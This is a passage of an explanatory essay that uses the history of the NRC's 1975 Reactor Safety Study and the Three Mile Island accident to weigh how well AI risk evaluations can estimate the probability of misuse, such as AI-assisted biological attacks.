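Nuclear engineers faced the same objection in the 1970s, when no accident at an American commercial reactor had killed a member of the public. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) couldn't estimate the risk of a major accident by counting past ones. Its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, broke possible accidents into steps, such as a pipe breaking, the emergency cooling then failing, and the containment building leaking. The team estimated the probability of each step, often from records of how pumps, valves and operators had performed, and combined the estimates. If a certain pipe broke once in 1,000 years of operation and the cooling then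 failed one time in 100, that sequence would happen once in 100,000 years.

The study estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites, and supporters of nuclear power emphasized the comparison. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its numbers. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

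Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. A valve stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but the *Reactor Safety Study* had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk. The accident made the study's method look much more credible, and official inquiries recommended using it more widely. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own vulnerabilities, and in 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using such analysis more widely in regulation.

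The accident didn't support the study's numbers, however. If American plants had about 500 years of combined operation by then, the study's estimate implied only about a 2.5% chance of a meltdown so soon. The engineers had been better at identifying how an accident might happen than at estimating how often. The same may well be true of AI evaluators, in which case their tests would be more useful for deciding what to guard against than for estimating the probability of an attack.

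The analysis was useful in 1979 because somebody had done it before the accident, although it is largely true that the method needed an incident before regulators fully accepted it.

Nuclear power differs from AI in several ways that weaken the comparison. Engineers had years of data on pumps and valves, whereas AI risk assessments must account for human attackers, who look for weak points and may switch methods when one fails. Reactors also change slowly, while the developers in the Hong trial released two new models before it ended. The NRC could commission a study, submit it to outside review and publicly withdraw its support, whereas AI developers still do much of their own testing and set many of their own thresholds. The nuclear industry was also lucky that its first major American accident destroyed a reactor without killing anyone, while the first biological attack carried out with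 AI's help might kill people.
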